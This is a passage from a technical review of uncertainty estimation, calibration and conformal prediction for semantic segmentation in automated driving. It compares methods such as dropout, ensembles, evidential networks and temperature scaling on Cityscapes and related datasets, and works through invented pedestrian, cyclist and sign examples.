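For a single class the equation becomes m_c(1 − m_c) = E[p_c(1 − p_c)] + Var(p_c), and the last term is Bayesian SegNet's uncertainty for that class. Take two invented pixels with two passes each, and let the classes be pedestrian, cyclist and street sign:

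| Passes | Mean | Total variance, pedestrian | Within passes | Between passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The mean and the total are the same for both pixels. At the first, each pass is fairly sure but the passes contradict each other, as they might with an unusual kind of bicycle. At the second, every pass finds the image equally ambiguous, as they might with a distant blur. (The variance here divides by the number of passes. Some authors divide by one fewer, which would give 0.32 instead of 0.16, and the two parts would no longer add up to the total.)

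The off-diagonal covariances add no information when there are only two classes, because whatever one class loses the other must gain, but they become useful with three. For example, one pixel might have passes of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and another (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), where the second and third values are for cyclist and sign. Both pixels have a mean of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and a variance of 0.0225 for each of cyclist and sign. But the covariance between cyclist and sign is +0.0225 at the first pixel and −0.0225 at the second.

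A positive value means the two probabilities rise and fall together from pass to pass, and a negative value means one rises as the other falls, as *Uncertainty-aware Evaluation of Time-Series Classification for Online Handwriting Recognition with Domain Shift* (2022) explains for handwritten characters. At the first pixel, the probability of a pedestrian varies between passes, while at the second it stays the same and the probabilities of the other classes vary. Only the Cov(p) term can be positive off the diagonal, because the off-diagonal entries of the within-pass term are averages of −p_i·p_j.

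A full table is too large to produce for every pixel. With the 19 Cityscapes classes, each table has 190 different entries, which adds up to about 400 million for one full-size image. But sending 190 numbers for each detected object would be easy.

Researchers have mostly proposed class-by-class measures for classifying whole images. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives the example of a handwritten digit that was hard for a network to classify. The network's estimate of data uncertainty was reliable for the digit 4 but not for 2 and 6, so the remedy would be to collect more images of 2s and 6s. A single number for the whole image would have shown only that the prediction was uncertain. In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Sale, Hofman and colleagues also argue that class-by-class measures improve decisions in which some errors are more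 serious than others.

### Entropy and mutual information

Most segmentation studies use single numbers instead. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the mean distribution, H(m). Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the separate passes:

I = H(m) − (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t)

Mutual information is zero if all the passes give the same distribution, and it grows as they disagree. The two pixels in the table above both have a predictive entropy of 0.69, but their mutual information is 0.37 where the passes contradict each other and 0 where they agree. Predictive entropy therefore includes both kinds of uncertainty, while mutual information covers only model uncertainty. Like entropy, mutual information doesn't identify the competing classes.

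In *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, Mukhoti and Gal (2018) compared predictive entropy and mutual information on Cityscapes with a DeepLab-v3+ network. Mutual information was high inside objects that were hard for the network to classify, such as the bonnet of the camera car. Predictive entropy was also high along the edges of people and cars. They divided the images into patches of 4 by 4 pixels and counted how many of the wrongly labelled patches had above-average uncertainty. With dropout, predictive entropy was above average in 89.6% of them and mutual information in 67.2%.

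Part of that gap may come from the thresholds, because each measure's cut-off was its own average, so the measures flagged different numbers of patches. It still makes sense that the combined measure catches more errors, since a network can mislabel a blurred patch even when all its passes give similar estimates of the blur.

### Learning the noise

Dropout passes reveal data uncertainty only indirectly, through how spread out the class probabilities are in each pass. In 2017, Kendall and Gal designed a network to estimate it directly by outputting both a score and a noise level for each class. The software repeatedly adds random noise of that size to the scores and applies softmax, then averages the results. During training, a high noise level reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction but also limits the reward for a correct one. The network therefore learns to raise the noise level where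 labels are hard to predict, without anyone marking those places by hand.

Only the final step repeats, so this adds negligible computing time. Estimating model uncertainty still required 50 passes with dropout. Because their network had dropout throughout and the graphics card lacked the memory to run many passes at once, they estimated a slowdown of about 50 times, from 150 milliseconds to 7.5 seconds per image.

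Learned noise and dropout sampling improved the labels only slightly. Mean intersection over union on CamVid was 67.1% with neither method, 67.4% with learned noise, 67.2% with dropout sampling and 67.5% with both. The two kinds of uncertainty, each used alone, ranked the pixels in nearly the same order of reliability. Kendall and Gal suggested that a network that models only one kind partly compensates for the missing one.

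They also tested whether model and data uncertainty behave as their definitions require. Model uncertainty should shrink with more training data, and it fell by about 30% when they trained on the full CamVid training set instead of a quarter of it. It rose almost ninefold when they ran the street-trained network on indoor scenes. They concluded that data uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar images. But in their own segmentation results it more than doubled on the indoor scenes, from 0.111 to 0.264, so the separation, though useful, is imperfect.

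*Uncertainty Estimations by Softplus normalization* repeats three mathematical objections that earlier work raised to Kendall and Gal's method. The method describes variation in the raw scores, not in the probabilities. It doesn't take into account that the class probabilities already determine a label's covariance. And it gives each class independent noise, so its data uncertainty can't reflect correlations between classes. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) adds that if the two kinds of uncertainty are separated in the scores and each is then converted to an entropy, the entropies may not add up to the total. The covariance equation avoids these problems because it works directly with the probabilities.

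### Ensembles and faster copies

An ensemble replaces the random dropout passes with separate networks. Engineers train the same design several times from different random starting weights, run every copy on the image, and compute the mean, covariance and mutual information of the outputs with the same formulas used for dropout. Separately trained copies tend to differ more usefully than random subsets of one network, but the car has to store and run all of them.

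In *DUDES*, Landgraf, Wursthorn and colleagues (2023) used an ensemble of ten networks that took 217.1 milliseconds per Cityscapes image, compared with 18.3 for a single network. To reduce this time, they trained another network, the "student", to reproduce the ensemble's uncertainty in a single pass, a technique called distillation. The student took 18.5 milliseconds. Its average uncertainty was close to the ensemble's for people (0.117 against 0.109) and traffic signs (0.097 against 0.102), but well above it for bicycles (0.150 against 0.108).

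The DUDES student learns only one uncertainty value per pixel, for the class it predicts, so it provides none for the other classes. Landgraf and colleagues acknowledged this limitation but saw little practical harm in it, because the remaining values are "usually discarded anyway". Holder and Shafique had earlier distilled the uncertainty of every class, and their student's mean intersection over union was 4.2 points lower than its ensemble's, while the DUDES student's was 2.5 points higher than its ensemble's. However, the DUDES student started with weights trained on a large image collection and its ensemble did not, so the comparison doesn't show how much distilling every class reduces accuracy.

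The student also learns its class probabilities from the correct labels, not from the ensemble's averaged distribution, so the probabilities it outputs for each class are ordinary single-network softmax values. A planner would get the ensemble's uncertainty about the label but not the ensemble's probabilities for the other classes.

### Counting evidence

Evidential networks try to get everything from one pass with no ensemble to copy. Instead of probabilities, the network outputs an amount of evidence e_c for each class, which can be zero but not negative. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible class distributions:

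α_c = e_c + 1,  S = Σ_c α_c,  p_c = α_c / S,  u = C / S

Here C is the number of classes, p_c is the expected probability of class c, and u is the overall uncertainty. With 19 classes and no evidence, S is 19, every class has a probability of about 0.05, and u is 1. If the network assigns 40 units of evidence to pedestrian and 40 to cyclist, S is 99, each of the two has a probability of 0.41, and u falls to 0.19. The output therefore distinguishes an object with strong evidence for two classes from one with no evidence for any class.

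The evidential form limits what the network can represent about competing classes. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that a Dirichlet distribution's covariance depends only on its mean and on S, so the distribution can't represent different patterns of disagreement around the same mean. The covariance's off-diagonal terms are never positive, so a Dirichlet can't reproduce the invented pixel above, where the cyclist and sign probabilities rise and fall together. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the Dirichlet with a more flexible distribution and uses it to calculate data and model uncertainty for each class.

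Evidence on how well this works for driving is mixed. In *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving*, Hammam (2026) trained a camera network with a Dirichlet output on Cityscapes and reports that it made fewer overconfident errors and segmented better than the baseline. But an evidential network came last on every quality measure in a comparison of methods on the same dataset.

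### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) made that comparison in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*. They added a decoder to the encoder of SAM2, a segmentation model that Meta trained on a very large image collection, and tested four ways of obtaining uncertainty. Their "sub-ensemble" has one shared encoder and ten decoders, so it needs less computation than ten full networks. Test-time augmentation runs flipped and rescaled copies of the image through one network and averages the outputs. The dropout version used ten passes.

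| Method, on Cityscapes | Mean intersection over union | Calibration error | Wrong pixels flagged as uncertain | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 76.6% | 0.95% | 76.2% | 59 ms |
| Test-time augmentation | 76.8% | 1.76% | 81.3% | 203 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 76.1% | 1.30% | 80.2% | 656 ms |
| Sub-ensemble | 74.4% | 0.65% | 91.7% | 315 ms |
| Evidential | 70.8% | 4.97% | 51.1% | 73 ms |

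Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A pixel counted as uncertain if its entropy was above the median for its image, so half the pixels in each image were uncertain, and a random score would flag about half of the errors. The evidential network flagged barely more than that. Its training method differed from Hammam's, which may partly explain why the two results differ.

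The sub-ensemble was clearly the best at flagging errors and had the lowest calibration error, but it lost two points of segmentation accuracy and took five times as long as a single pass. Dropout was the slowest method and only slightly better than a single pass at flagging errors.

The ranking of the methods changed with the weather. On Cityscapes images with artificial rain, test-time augmentation had the lowest calibration error, at 0.84% compared with 5.09% for a single pass. In artificial fog, the single pass had the lowest calibration error, at 3.09%. The sub-ensemble still flagged the most errors in fog, at 89.5%, and was a close second to test-time augmentation in rain.

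*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) tested full ensembles of four networks on MUAD, another driving dataset. The ensembles were best on most measures, including segmentation accuracy, but were less well calibrated than a single network. Ensembles thus have the strongest record at identifying errors, while the best-calibrated method depends on the network and the images.

In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) tested 39 configurations with three encoders on Cityscapes and on VIPER, a set of simulated driving images. The configurations combined dropout, test-time augmentation and predictions from earlier video frames, but did not include separately trained ensembles. These methods did not reliably improve on a single pass across all the tasks for any combination of dataset and encoder. Test-time augmentation was a good simple choice in many cases. A single pass was often better than the sampling methods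 at spotting images with errors in panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects.

Dropout's poor results may be partly due to how engineers configure it. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that switching off more units improved calibration but made the labels less accurate. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found little benefit beyond 20 to 30 passes in tests on images of blood vessels. In those tests, dropout also tended to mark large regions as somewhat uncertain instead of locating the errors.

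Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, like Smith and Ferrie, scored the overall uncertainty and the confidence in the chosen label. Neither these comparisons nor the 2015 tests measured how often the true class ranked second when the chosen label was wrong, which leaves a gap for the choice between pedestrian, cyclist and sign.

### Is softmax only relative?

Kendall and colleagues justified sampling by arguing that softmax gives only relative probabilities, while dropout gives an "absolute" measure of model uncertainty. Their evidence was a figure comparing the two for the car class in one street scene.

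The claim about softmax is true in one sense. Adding the same amount to every score leaves softmax's output unchanged, so scores of 12.0, 11.8 and 10.6 produce the same probabilities as 2.0, 1.8 and 0.6. If the overall level of the scores carries information about how familiar an object is, softmax discards that information.

The probabilities are still relative after sampling, because their means over the passes also add up to 100% across the same list of classes. Sampling adds a measure of spread, which depends on how many units the engineers choose to switch off and in which layers. With a dropout rate of zero, the variance would be zero for every object, even an unfamiliar one.

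The spread helps more in some experiments than in others. In Mukhoti and Gal's experiment, the entropy of a single softmax pass identified 70.7% of the wrong patches, compared with 89.6% for dropout. In the 2026 comparison by Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, the difference was only four percentage points, 76.2% against 80.2%. A single softmax pass identified most of the errors in both comparisons, and the advantage of dropout seems to depend on the network.

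### What the planner needs from all this

For a planner that minimises expected cost, the mean distribution is enough. Expected cost is a weighted sum of the class probabilities, so averaging the costs over the passes gives the same result as calculating the cost once from the averaged probabilities:

E[Σ_c p_c · C(a, c)] = Σ_c m_c · C(a, c)

Suppose two passes give a pedestrian probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the only alternative is a street sign. With the invented penalties used earlier for a shape at the edge of the lane, slowing down has an expected penalty of 9.2 under one pass and 2.8 under the other, which average to 6. If both passes give 0.5, the average is also 6. In both cases, braking hard averages 8 and keeping speed averages 50, so the planner should slow down, and splitting the uncertainty into two kinds would not change that decision.

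Sampling can still change the car's decision by changing the mean. If nine passes give a 0.1% chance of a pedestrian and a tenth gives 30%, the mean is about 3.1%, which is above the 2.2% at which slowing down becomes better than keeping speed. With only a single pass that gave 0.1%, the car would have kept its speed.

Kängsepp and Kull (2022), in *Calibrated Perception Uncertainty Across Objects and Regions in Bird’s-Eye-View*, drew up a list of what perception should report to a planner. It includes the probability that each detected object exists, distributions over its location, shape and future path, and the probability that an undetected object lies ahead. They want all of these to match observed frequencies, but they don't ask for separate data and model uncertainty. (They don't ask for class probabilities either. Their experiments detected only pedestrians.)

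Separating data uncertainty from model uncertainty becomes useful when the planner can also slow the car to get a clearer view, because a clearer view is more likely to resolve data uncertainty than model uncertainty. The separation can also help flag unfamiliar objects and choose images for retraining. One extra number per object, such as the mutual information, may be enough for these purposes.

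Some current designs output the extra number but not the distribution. Hammam's system calculates a probability for every class at every pixel, but the module that combines the pixels into objects reports only a class label, an average uncertainty and an average Dirichlet strength (S in the formulas above) for each object. The planner can't calculate the expected cost of any action without averaged class probabilities, which would add only 19 numbers per object.

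## Whether the reported probabilities can be trusted

The nineteen extra probabilities per object help a planner only if they are roughly right. If a network gives a thousand objects a 3% chance of being a pedestrian, about thirty of them should be pedestrians. A network is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies in this way. Many networks are poorly calibrated, and the usual tests can miss the errors that matter most for driving.

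### Calibrated for the label, for a class, or for everything

Most studies test only the confidence in the chosen label. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, write the condition as

P(y = ŷ | q_ŷ) = q_ŷ

where ŷ is the label, q_ŷ is its reported probability and y is the true class. Of all the pixels that a network labels with 80% confidence, 80% should have the right label.

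Calibration can also apply to a single class, whether or not it is the label. For cyclists, it means that 5% of the pixels with a reported cyclist probability of 5% show a cyclist. The strictest version requires that, among all pixels with the same reported distribution over classes, the share of pixels in each class equals its reported probability.

A network can pass the label test and still cause a planner to choose the wrong action. Suppose it gives 100 objects the same distribution, with 0.50 for pedestrian, 0.40 for cyclist and 0.10 for street sign, and the objects turn out to be 50 pedestrians, 10 cyclists and 40 signs. The label "pedestrian" is right half the time, as reported. But with the invented penalties used earlier, braking hard has the lower expected penalty under the reported probabilities (5.6, against 8.4 for slowing down), while slowing down has the lower expected penalty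 under the true frequencies (6.6, against 7.4 for braking hard).

Testing the cyclist class separately would catch that error but can miss others. Suppose 200 objects each have a reported cyclist probability of 0.40, and the main alternative is pedestrian for 100 of them and sign for the other 100. If 60 of the first group and 20 of the second are cyclists, the overall rate matches the reported 40%, but the probability is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

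Minimising expected cost therefore requires the whole predicted distribution to be calibrated. This is hard to test directly because, with 19 classes, almost no two pixels have the same predicted distribution.

### How a good average hides a bad cyclist

The standard measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the pixels into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of labels that are right:

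ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of pixels in bin b, N is the total, acc_b is the share with the right label and conf_b is the average confidence. An invented image of 10,000 pixels shows how it works:

| Confidence bin | Pixels | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Added to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 9,700 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 0.5 points | 0.49 |
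| 0.7 to 0.8 | 200 | 75% | 65% | 10 points | 0.20 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 55% | 25% | 30 points | 0.30 |

The ECE is only about 1% because it weights each bin by its number of pixels. If the 9,700 pixels are road and sky and the last hundred are the only cyclist in view, the network's confidence on the cyclist is more than double what it should be. Weighting the three bins equally would raise the error to 13.5%.

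Something similar happened in the brain scans that Kirscher and colleagues used alongside street scenes. One form of recalibration reduced the ECE from 34% to almost zero, mostly by correcting the background, but the equally weighted error nearly doubled, from 8.7% to 16.6%.

Kängsepp and Kull found an even larger contrast in a driving model that marks pedestrians on an overhead grid of 40,000 cells. Its ECE per cell was 0.035%, but a typical pedestrian covers only five cells, so a model that reported no pedestrians at all would have an ECE of 0.125% with ten people in view. When Kängsepp and Kull combined the cells into detected objects, the probability that an object was there was off by 18.4 percentage points on average. Recalibrating the cells reduced this error only to 11.0 points, while a separate recalibration of the objects reduced it to 1.8.

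### Errors at one or two per cent

A cautious planner depends on small probabilities, which these scores barely test. In the earlier example with a pedestrian and a sign, slowing down became the better choice at a pedestrian probability of 2.2%. If a network reports 1% where the true rate is 3%, the car keeps its speed when it should slow down, although the error is only two percentage points. ECE for the label doesn't use the pedestrian probability when the label is "street sign". Even a test of the pedestrian class with ten equal bins puts all probabilities from 0 to 10% into one bin, where reports of 1% that are too low can cancel out reports of 6% that are too high.

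Checking small probabilities also takes a lot of data. If 1,000 objects each have a reported 1% probability of being a pedestrian, about ten should be pedestrians, but chance alone could easily make it five or fifteen. Counting pixels instead of objects doesn't solve this, because predictions for pixels on the same signpost tend to be right or wrong together.

Kängsepp and Kull estimated the chance that the model had missed a pedestrian in an area of 10 by 20 metres ahead of the car. Their 4,096 test frames contained only 30 missed pedestrians, a rate of about 0.7%. The ECE of the raw estimate was 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. Recalibrating the cells raised it to 6.9 points, while recalibrating the combined estimate reduced it to 0.3. With 30 cases, even that last figure is uncertain, and Kängsepp and Kull asked for more data.

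### Two datasets that err in opposite directions

Driving datasets rarely include class probabilities. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, knew of only one public dataset that did, Lyft Level 5, and released a second, PUP, to study motion forecasts. They reported the mean entropy for each type of road user:

| Mean entropy (nats) | Lyft Level 5 | PUP |
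|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| Pedestrian | 0.01 | 1.44 |
| Bicycle | 0.09 | 1.60 |

(A nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. The highest possible value is 1.39 for Lyft's four classes and 2.40 for PUP's eleven.)

Lyft's distributions are almost one-hot, and Ivanovic and colleagues call them overconfident. Low entropy alone doesn't prove this, since a very accurate classifier would also have low entropy. But if the probabilities are calibrated, the error rate can't exceed the mean entropy divided by 2 ln 2. For Lyft's pedestrians that limit is about 0.7%, while Ivanovic and colleagues put the best accuracy on similar tasks at 92% to 97%, which means at least 3% errors. The pedestrian probabilities are therefore plausibly overconfident. For bicycles the limit is 6.5%, so the entropy alone doesn't show whether the probabilities are overconfident.

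PUP seems to have the opposite problem. Its probabilities come from a perception system that was right 96.8% of the time. For a calibrated classifier with K classes and an error rate ε, the mean entropy H̄ has an upper limit:

H̄ ≤ −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) + ε ln(K − 1)

The mean entropy reaches the limit when every object has the same top probability, 1 − ε, and the other classes share the rest equally. With ε = 0.032 and K = 11, the first two terms add up to 0.142 and the last is 0.074, so the mean entropy should be at most about 0.22 nats.

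PUP's cars have a mean entropy of 1.10, five times that limit, and its pedestrians and bicycles are further above it. A calibrated classifier with that mean entropy would be wrong at least 24% of the time. This suggests the probabilities are strongly underconfident. The main caveat is that Ivanovic and colleagues measured the accuracy on a separate set of human-annotated data from the same region. If those objects were much easier to classify than PUP's, the true error rate in PUP could be higher and the mismatch smaller, but the error rate would have to be several times higher to remove the mismatch.

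Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence in one respect, because the planner still accounts for the alternatives. But it would cause needless braking. If the model gives a car a 76% probability of being a car and splits the rest equally among the other ten classes, "pedestrian" gets 2.4%.

### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Engineers can often correct such errors without retraining the network. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number T before softmax:

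p_c = exp(f_c / T) / Σ_k exp(f_k / T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the labels stay the same. Engineers choose the temperature T on labelled images that the network did not train on, usually by minimising the average of −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the true class.

A temperature T of 2 moderately changes the invented pixel's probabilities, from 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12 to 0.42, 0.38 and 0.21. For the confident pixel, with scores of 6.0, 1.0 and 0.0, the top probability falls from 99% to 88%, while the cyclist probability, which matters more to a planner, rises tenfold from 0.7% to 7%. Small probabilities are thus very sensitive to T, and road, buildings and sky largely determine T because they fill most of the image.

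Class-wise methods give each class its own correction. Vector scaling multiplies each class's score by its own factor and adds an offset. Matrix scaling also lets the score for one class affect the others, so it could in principle correct for a network that confuses cyclists with pedestrians. With 20 classes, matrix scaling has 420 adjustable numbers, compared with one for temperature scaling.

Kirscher and colleagues tested these ideas on Cityscapes with an ensemble of five networks. They fitted each correction on 50 images and tested it on 400 others. "Boundary-aware" error accounts for a pixel's distance from the edge of an object, and the Dice score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

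| Cityscapes result (%) | ECE | Boundary-aware error | Error with equal bin weights | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 6.3 | 18.2 | 12.5 | 71.7 |
| Ensemble | 4.4 | 13.6 | 7.9 | 78.1 |
| Ensemble, temperature scaling | 1.1 | 6.9 | 2.5 | 78.1 |
| Ensemble, matrix scaling | 3.3 | 9.8 | 3.7 | 64.8 |
| Ensemble, class-wise scaling with fixed order | 3.5 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 78.1 |

Correcting with a single number gave the best results on all three calibration measures. Matrix scaling changed 3.2% of the labels and lowered segmentation quality by 13 points, probably in part because 50 images are too few to fit its many parameters. The last row shows a method that Kirscher and colleagues designed to avoid this. It uses a separate correction for each top label but never changes the order of the classes.

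Local temperature scaling uses a small network to choose a temperature for each pixel, so it can treat a blurred edge differently from the middle of a road. In another version of the ensemble, which averaged raw scores instead of probabilities, it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) only from 1.2% to 1.0% and the boundary-aware error only from 7.9% to 7.5%.

Matrix scaling and local temperature scaling can correct two pixels differently even when their softmax probabilities are identical. This happens because adding a constant to all of a pixel's scores doesn't change its softmax probabilities but can change the output of these methods. Kirscher and colleagues removed this flaw by using the logarithms of the probabilities as input, which usually improved calibration as well.

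Recalibration would probably help with PUP, where a temperature below 1 would sharpen the distributions. It could do less for Lyft, because any probability listed as exactly zero would stay zero at every temperature.

### Rain, night and large pretrained models

A temperature or method that gives good calibration in clear weather may not do so in rain. In the SAM2-based tests described earlier, Landgraf and colleagues found that artificial rain raised the single-pass ECE about fivefold and lowered mean intersection over union from 76.6% to 46.7%. Their sub-ensemble was the best calibrated method on ordinary images, but in rain its ECE was 7.07%, worse than that of a single pass.

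*The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results* (Yu, Zuo et al., 2023) describes a harder test with simulated street scenes. The training images had no rain, fog or snow, while the test images included all three and types of object missing from training. The baseline, an ordinary DeepLabV3+ network with its top softmax probability as the confidence, had a calibration error of 28.8%. The best entry reduced this to 5.3%. Because the challenge combined bad weather with unfamiliar objects, the 28.8% can't be attributed to the weather alone.

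Researchers often study real weather with ACDC, a set of street images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. *DA-Cal* (2026) uses it to study recalibration for conditions with no labelled images, as when a car enters a snowstorm. Its calibration scores give the classes balanced weight so that common classes don't dominate. This better reflects calibration on rarer classes such as cyclists, though a balanced average can still hide poor calibration in one class.

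There is some evidence that large pretrained models give trustworthy probabilities. The BRAVO challenge tested networks on ACDC and on images with artificial rain, lens flare or added objects. According to *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (2024), the winning entry added a very simple output layer to DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on a large image collection. *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024) reports that all the team's models had relatively low calibration errors, even without recalibration.

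The size of the pretraining may not explain the low errors. The team described errors as low for all its models, including one pretrained on a much smaller collection. Landgraf and colleagues' network also had a large pretrained encoder, but its error still rose fivefold in rain. When they trained the same design on 795 indoor images, its ECE was 16.8%.

### Does the uncertainty mark the errors?

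Another kind of test checks whether a network is uncertain where it is wrong, which is different from calibration. A network that is right on 95% of its pixels and reports 95% confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to locate the errors. A network that reports 60% for every correct pixel and 50% for every wrong one is badly calibrated, but a threshold at 55% would separate all the errors from the correct pixels.

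Mukhoti and Gal proposed three measures for this in 2018, all based on the small image patches described earlier:

- p(accurate | certain) is the share of the certain patches that are accurate.
- p(uncertain | inaccurate) is the share of the inaccurate patches that are uncertain.
- PAvPU is the share of all patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain.

Their experiment shows how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ. After temperature scaling, a plain network had an ECE of 1.8% and a version with dropout had 1.6%, so the two were almost equally well calibrated. But dropout was much better at identifying the inaccurate patches, as the earlier comparison showed. The temperatures were 4.7 and 3.1, so both networks had been far too confident before the correction.

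PAvPU can mislead because most patches are accurate. A network that never reported uncertainty would have a PAvPU equal to its patch accuracy, presumably around 95% here, while the dropout network scored 79%. The share of inaccurate patches with high uncertainty has the opposite weakness, since a network can reach 100% by marking every patch as uncertain. Each number is hard to interpret without the other or a fixed limit on how many patches count as uncertain.

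Newer studies confirm that better calibration does not always come with better detection of errors or unfamiliar objects. In Landgraf and colleagues' rain test, the single pass's calibration became much worse, but the share of wrong pixels with above-median entropy rose slightly, from 76% to 81%. In the 2023 challenge, the entry that was worst at detecting unfamiliar objects had the sixth-lowest calibration error of the 16 entries with a valid score. Smith and Ferrie found that combining several sources of samples showed the most promise for calibration but did not otherwise beat simpler methods.

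*Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Some and Namboodiri, 2024) tested existing networks without retraining them. On Cityscapes, it flagged up to 10% of the pixels in each image as doubtful, starting with those with the highest entropy. For SegFormer, a transformer network, the flagged pixels contained 83% of the errors. But about three quarters of the flagged pixels were classified correctly, so a car that braked for every doubtful patch would brake far too often.

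Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong pixel has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. SegFormer scored 0.92 overall and 0.97 for sky, but only 0.82 for riders and 0.76 for poles, both among its five worst classes. The overall score is again better than the score for a class that matters to a driver.

In a test by Some and Namboodiri, networks trained on Cityscapes did much worse on 50 night images from Zurich. The score of an older convolutional network fell from 0.93 to 0.61, and that of OneFormer, a large transformer network, fell from 0.86 to 0.59. Segmentation also got much worse, with OneFormer's mean intersection over union dropping from 67% to 38%. The test changed both the city and the light, so it doesn't show how much a new city alone would matter. Entropy would have given a planner little warning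 of errors on those streets.

Even a perfect warning that a label is wrong doesn't identify the alternatives, and Ivanovic and colleagues give rare figures on these for the system behind PUP. The true class was the system's first choice in 96.8% of cases, among its top two in 97.7% and among its top three in 99.2%. So when the label was wrong, the second choice was right only about 28% of the time, and the third about 47%. The distribution was still useful, since it ranked the true class second or third in three quarters of the errors, but a planner that considered only the second choice would have missed the true class in most errors.

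## Reporting several classes, or none of them

When the top label is wrong, the true class may rank below second, so a planner needs a rule for how many classes to consider. A prediction set is a list of classes built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. It can contain one class for a clear object and several for an unclear one. The perception system can also assign belief to a group of classes, fall back to a broader class, or flag an object as unlike any of the known classes.

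### Building a prediction set

Engineers usually build prediction sets with split conformal prediction, which works with any trained network that outputs class probabilities:

1. Set aside n labelled objects that the network did not train on.
2. Give each one the score 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network assigned to its true class. High scores mark the network's worst results.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
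4. For a new object, list every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

The result comes with a guarantee:

P(true class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose there are 19 held-out objects and α is 10%. Then q is the score at position 20 × 0.9 = 18, the second-highest. If the network gave the true class a probability of 0.15 in its worst case, 0.30 in its second worst and more in all the others, q is 0.70 and the cut-off is 0.30. An object with probabilities of 0.48 for pedestrian, 0.40 for cyclist and 0.12 for street sign gets the set {pedestrian, cyclist}. Swapping the cyclist and street sign probabilities changes the set to {pedestrian, street sign} but leaves the entropy unchanged, so the set shows which class competes with pedestrian and the entropy does not.

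The guarantee assumes that the new object is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every order of the 20 objects is equally likely. The new object's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 lowest, in which case the true class passes the cut-off. The probabilities don't have to be calibrated, and even a poor network meets the target, but with longer lists. A stricter target needs more held-out objects, at least 99 for 99% coverage. With only 19, the set would have to include every class.

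Driving data is unlikely to be exchangeable. Consecutive video frames show mostly the same objects, and engineers may collect the held-out images on summer afternoons for a car that will drive on winter nights. Mossina, Dalmau and Andéol (2024), in *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation*, call guarantees for sequences such as real-time video a major unsolved challenge.

### Driving with a list

A planner can apply the worst-case rule to the classes in the set, using the conformal cut-off as the threshold the rule needs. With the invented penalties from earlier, the worst penalties for {pedestrian, cyclist} are 100 for keeping speed, 10 for slowing down and 6 for braking hard, so the car brakes hard. For {pedestrian, street sign} they are 100, 10 and 12, so the car slows down.

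*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that this is the right rule for a risk-averse planner that knows only the set and its coverage rate. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) shows that such a planner loses nothing by working from a set, provided that the set is optimised for the decision. In these proofs, "risk-averse" means only that the planner seeks the best result it can secure with a probability of at least 1 − α. It ignores how bad the outcomes are in the remaining cases, so with α at 10%, it would give a 5% chance of killing someone no more weight than a 5% chance of scratching the bumper.

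A planner that minimises expected penalty loses information it needs if it receives only a conformal set, because, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes, these sets carry no quantitative assessment of risk. If an object has a 0.80 probability of being a street sign and 0.20 of being a pedestrian, the cut-off of 0.30 leaves only {street sign}, which gives the planner no more information than the top label would. The car then keeps its speed at an expected penalty of 20, when slowing down would have reduced it to 3.6.

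Lowering the cut-off to 2.2%, the point where slowing down becomes worthwhile in the example, would put the pedestrian back on the list. But even a small chance of a sign would then keep the car from braking hard for a likely pedestrian. A perception system that sends the probabilities along with the list avoids both problems.

### Average coverage and the cyclist

A method can reach 90% coverage, or a low calibration error, and still do badly on one class. If 950 of 1,000 road users are cars and 50 are cyclists, prediction sets that include the right class for every car but for no cyclist have 95% coverage.

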